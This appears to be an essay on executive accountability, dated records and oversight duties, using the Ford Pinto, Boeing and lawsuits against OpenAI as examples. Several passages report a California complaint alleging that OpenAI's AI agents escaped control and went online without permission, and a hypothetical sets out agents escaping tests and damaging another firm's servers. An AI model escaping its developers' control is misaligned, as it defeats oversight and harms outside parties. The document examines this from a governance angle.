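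A 1972 crash badly burned a boy in a Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, citing evidence that crash-test results had gone up the chain of command and that senior management had decided to sell the car anyway.

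A current group of lawsuits against OpenAI involves a similar dispute about who decided. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its software flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI has said it did not know about until after the shooting.

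On 2 September 2026, people who were present filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman, adding to seven from April, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. One complaint claims that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that it was "ratified by Sam Altman". The lawyers make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet have direct proof. No court has ruled on it, and Lehane is not a defendant.

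OpenAI denies the allegation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He told NPR that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In his published comments, he did not name who made the decision.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI knew about the first account in June 2025, but the two sides disagree about who received the recommendation and who rejected it. The claim that Altman "ratified" the decision uses a term from California's punitive damages statute. If the decision went no higher than a team lead, the plaintiffs could still argue that OpenAI was negligent, but punitive damages would be much harder to win. One log entry recording the recommendation, its recipient, the decision and the date could show which side is right.

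That entry, if it exists, may take years to obtain. By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the American court to dismiss the suits, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The company argues that British Columbia is a better place to hear them. The province disagrees, partly because OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reports in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*.

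British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had similar trouble. In February, the commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and details of its dealings with the attacker. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and, in September, ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

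California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion also relies on what OpenAI knew, although the state is asking for court-ordered changes, civil penalties and the company's profits from the practices it objects to. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Those are different failings, because an executive can ignore a sign only after seeing it, while a company can miss one because nobody passed it on.

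According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it became aware of losing control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own report that staff saw agents online without permission in late May. OpenAI may mean that nobody understood the significance of this until July. The state could argue that OpenAI was reckless to run the later tests if it knew in May, or that its monitoring was poor if it didn't know until July.

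The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Internal messages would be much better evidence of who knew. By September, fifteen states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, The Next Web reports, which should make it harder to delete those messages. OpenAI's spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

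### Two leaders told on day 2

The same receipt date can help or hurt a leader, depending on what they do next. Suppose an agent at each of two companies gets onto the internet during a test on day 0, and a researcher sends the chief executive a note about it on day 2. Both chief executives sign to confirm that they have read it. The first stops the tests on day 3, informs the board's safety committee on day 4 and restarts on day 9, after staff have closed the gap and added a monitor. The second replies "noted, carry on" and tells nobody.

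On day 20, at both companies, an agent escapes through a different gap and damages another firm's servers.

| Who asks | The leader who stopped the tests | The leader who carried on |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator | Acted within a day | Knew for 18 days and did nothing |
| A shareholder | Minutes from day 4 show that the board heard and could respond | An officer kept a red flag from the board |
| The damaged firm, seeking compensation | May still win if the new safeguards were inadequate | Has strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable |
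| The damaged firm, seeking punitive damages | Will struggle to show conscious disregard | Can use the signed note as evidence of it |

Dated records help careful leaders and hurt careless ones. If neither company had kept one, the first chief executive would have trouble proving a quick response, and the second could claim never to have heard about the escape.

A chief executive may also have a good reason to carry on. The researcher might have reported that the agent reached only a harmless test page and that staff had already closed the gap. A note recording that reasoning on day 2 could protect the decision even if it turned out to be wrong, because courts give business leaders considerable leeway for honest mistakes. A note that says only "Noted, carry on" gives a court no reasoning to defer to. Passing a warning to someone else may not protect an executive either, as Gree's American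 chief executive found.

Even the careful leader's position is less safe than the table suggests, because jurors judge with hindsight. They will know about the damage on day 20, so a restart on day 9 that seemed sensible at the time may look rash to them. Some conscientious executives may therefore prefer not to sign anything.

### Whether such duties change conduct

Nobody appears to have measured whether dated records or oversight duties make AI developers act sooner. Evidence from other fields is mixed, and most of it concerns slightly different duties.

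Britain's Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibilities to named people in advance. In a review published in 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, and the survey did not measure how quickly bad news reached senior managers.

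Studies of derivative suits have better comparisons because 23 American states passed laws between 1989 and 2005 that made these suits harder to bring. The states did so at different times, so researchers could compare companies in states with and without the change. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in 2018 that companies voluntarily disclosed more after the threat of a suit fell. Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso later found that companies also innovated more. The threat of litigation seems to affect what companies do, but it may make them more guarded with information, as it did with note-taking at General Motors. Neither study covered safety findings.

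Requiring companies to tell outsiders about problems has some measurable benefit. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches had reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, and the researchers could not tell whether executives heard about breaches any sooner.

In 2014, the year of the General Motors scandal, carmakers recalled nearly 64 million vehicles in the United States, more than twice the previous record. Fear of being the next company investigated probably contributed. But a large recall of faulty airbags was also growing that year, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was due to the penalties.

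Boeing is a discouraging example. Its board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, and a court approved the directors' settlement in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing since workers removed and refitted the panel at Boeing's factory the previous September. When they asked for the record of who had done the work, Boeing said it could not find one and believed nobody had made one.
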